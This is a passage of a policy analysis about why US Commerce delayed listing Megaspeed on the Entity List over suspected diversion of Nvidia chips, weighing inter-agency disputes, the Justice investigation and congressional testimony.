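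These accounts are compatible. Commerce paused its inquiry because Justice asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Justice may have asked because the case had become serious enough for criminal charges, because Nvidia's contact worried investigators, or both. The order of events does not show that Nvidia caused the pause. A criminal investigation also threatens a company more than an administrative one does.

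The two Republican chairmen leading the House inquiry suspect that Jensen Huang may have had Nvidia act improperly on behalf of Megaspeed and Alice Huang, a question they raise in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted the approach to the government as a favour to her, Teter did not claim to know, but said that one "must consider the possibility".

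The criminal investigation does not explain why BIS took so long to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, because BIS listed the company while that investigation was still open. On 8 December 2026, two weeks after the listing, prosecutors replaced their March indictment in the Super Micro case with one that linked the shipments to Megaspeed. Prosecutors could have asked Commerce to delay a listing in 2025 to protect evidence, but no official has said publicly that they did.

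### How the intelligence reached Commerce

White House and intelligence officials had urged Lutnick and his senior advisers to act against Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025, according to Curi and Caputo. Their sources also say Kessler heard repeated warnings at meetings of deputy department heads. Lutnick was among the officials who received the memo in May 2026, shortly before a trip to China. Marco Rubio, both Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, oversaw the memo. If these accounts are accurate, Commerce knew of the agencies' concerns at least a year before the listing.

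Commerce also had a public warning that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. On 13 October 2025, Senator Cotton's office sent Lutnick its letter about the company, and the letter relied on press reports.

The strength of the secret evidence is less clear. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in November 2026 that US agencies were still trying to establish Alice Huang's relationship with China's Ministry of State Security. The Straits Times reported that the evidence so far suggested she was probably an asset who shared information, not a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the allegations of spying. Even if true, they would not prove diversion, because an executive can pass information to a foreign government without her company smuggling anything.

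Evidence about the chips is also inconsistent. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. That is far more than the $4.6 billion that C4ADS found Megaspeed had imported. The totals may cover different companies or use different prices, so an analyst would need to know how each was calculated before accepting both.

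BIS could add Megaspeed to the Entity List without settling these disputes, because a listing requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. When it finally did so, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

### The dispute between the Treasury and Commerce

At a meeting in the White House Situation Room on 5 November 2026, Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the list. Lutnick reportedly replied, "I don't know. I'll look into it." In a television appearance eight days later, Bessent would not discuss the meeting, but he said that the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen".

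That is only partly how the procedure works. The End-User Review Committee makes the decision, and its members are Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Its published rules allow a majority to add a company. If the Treasury took part, the three member agencies Bessent named would have had three of the five votes. Either nobody made a formal proposal to the committee, or Commerce, which chairs it and publishes its decisions, did not carry one through. The other agencies may share some responsibility if they complained for months without forcing a vote.

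Unnamed officials told Curi and Caputo that Lutnick resisted because he feared escalating the trade war with China. Rogelberg writes that the New York Times also reported that he had made this argument to senior White House officials. Commerce did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment, and Lutnick has not given a full public explanation.

The government's treatment of other firms fits the trade explanation. Megaspeed was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters had reported in June 2026 that the government was holding off on listing more than 100 other firms that officials considered security risks, including DeepSeek. A pause that broad makes it less likely that Commerce was protecting Megaspeed in particular.

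Commerce was also working closely with Nvidia on sales to China. In early 2026, Kessler sent Teter draft security conditions for exporting H200s, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and at Kessler's request reported their comments on an interagency call. This shows how much the same officials depended on Nvidia's help to promote exports while Justice was investigating Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's largest customers. It is not evidence that anyone shielded Megaspeed.

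BIS filed the rule on 23 November, 18 days after the Situation Room meeting and hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The official publication date was 25 November. The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix, and sets a presumption that BIS will refuse licences to supply them. BIS has not cited any new evidence received that month. The visible change was in political pressure, although officials may also have received classified information.

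### The congressional inquiries

Two House committees interviewed Huang for 11 hours on 1 December and Teter the next day. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. At that hearing, Scott promised to establish "who knew what and when they knew it" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times in his House interview, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Lawmakers' summaries need checking too. Sharpe Research compared 32 of their statements about Teter's interview with the transcript and judged 12 accurate and 14 right only in part or in substance. Three were not in the transcript, and it could not check the other three.

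So far Congress has learned much more about Nvidia than about Commerce. Lutnick agreed in November to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, though whether that date still stands is unconfirmed.

### Information or a decision

Better intelligence might well have helped before the June 2025 inspection, though it seems less likely to have helped afterward. BIS took months to carry out an inspection after it first became suspicious, and it apparently did not know what Singapore's police knew. A joint team like the one Chung proposes could have compared the two inquiries and asked agencies to find out what was in the crates in Malaysia. Learning this earlier might have stopped a large part of Megaspeed's purchases.

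From the autumn of 2025, the evidence points more strongly to the listing decision as the cause of the delay. Several agencies reportedly wanted to act, the legal standard was low, and Commerce's leaders had heard the warnings. A joint team would mainly have sent more reports to officials who had already received some. Commerce may have had legitimate reasons to wait, such as doubts about the evidence or a wish to preserve a trade truce. But weighing a known risk against trade relations is a policy choice, and more intelligence would change it only by making the risk look larger or more certain.

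Much of the evidence for this second interpretation comes from unnamed officials at agencies that were in dispute with Commerce. These officials have an interest in saying they gave clear warnings. Bessent's statement is on the record, but he too was defending his department.

Megaspeed is also unusual. It bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, knew Nvidia's leaders and came to the attention of the cabinet. A front company that orders 50 servers would probably never become the subject of a dispute between two cabinet secretaries, and for companies like that, a lack of information may be the main obstacle to enforcement. The public knows about the delay only because of the scandal, so we can't tell from this case how often Commerce sets warnings aside.

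A few records would settle most of the open questions. The intelligence reports that BIS received in 2024 and 2025, with their dates, would show whether investigators lacked facts or had facts they did not use. The listing committee's files would show when an agency first proposed Megaspeed, how each member voted and whether Commerce held the proposal back. Any written request from Justice to pause the inquiry would show whether Justice asked before or after Teter's contact, and whether prosecutors also wanted a listing delayed. Nvidia's "no sell" list should record the day the block began, and its sales records would show what Megaspeed bought in the months before.
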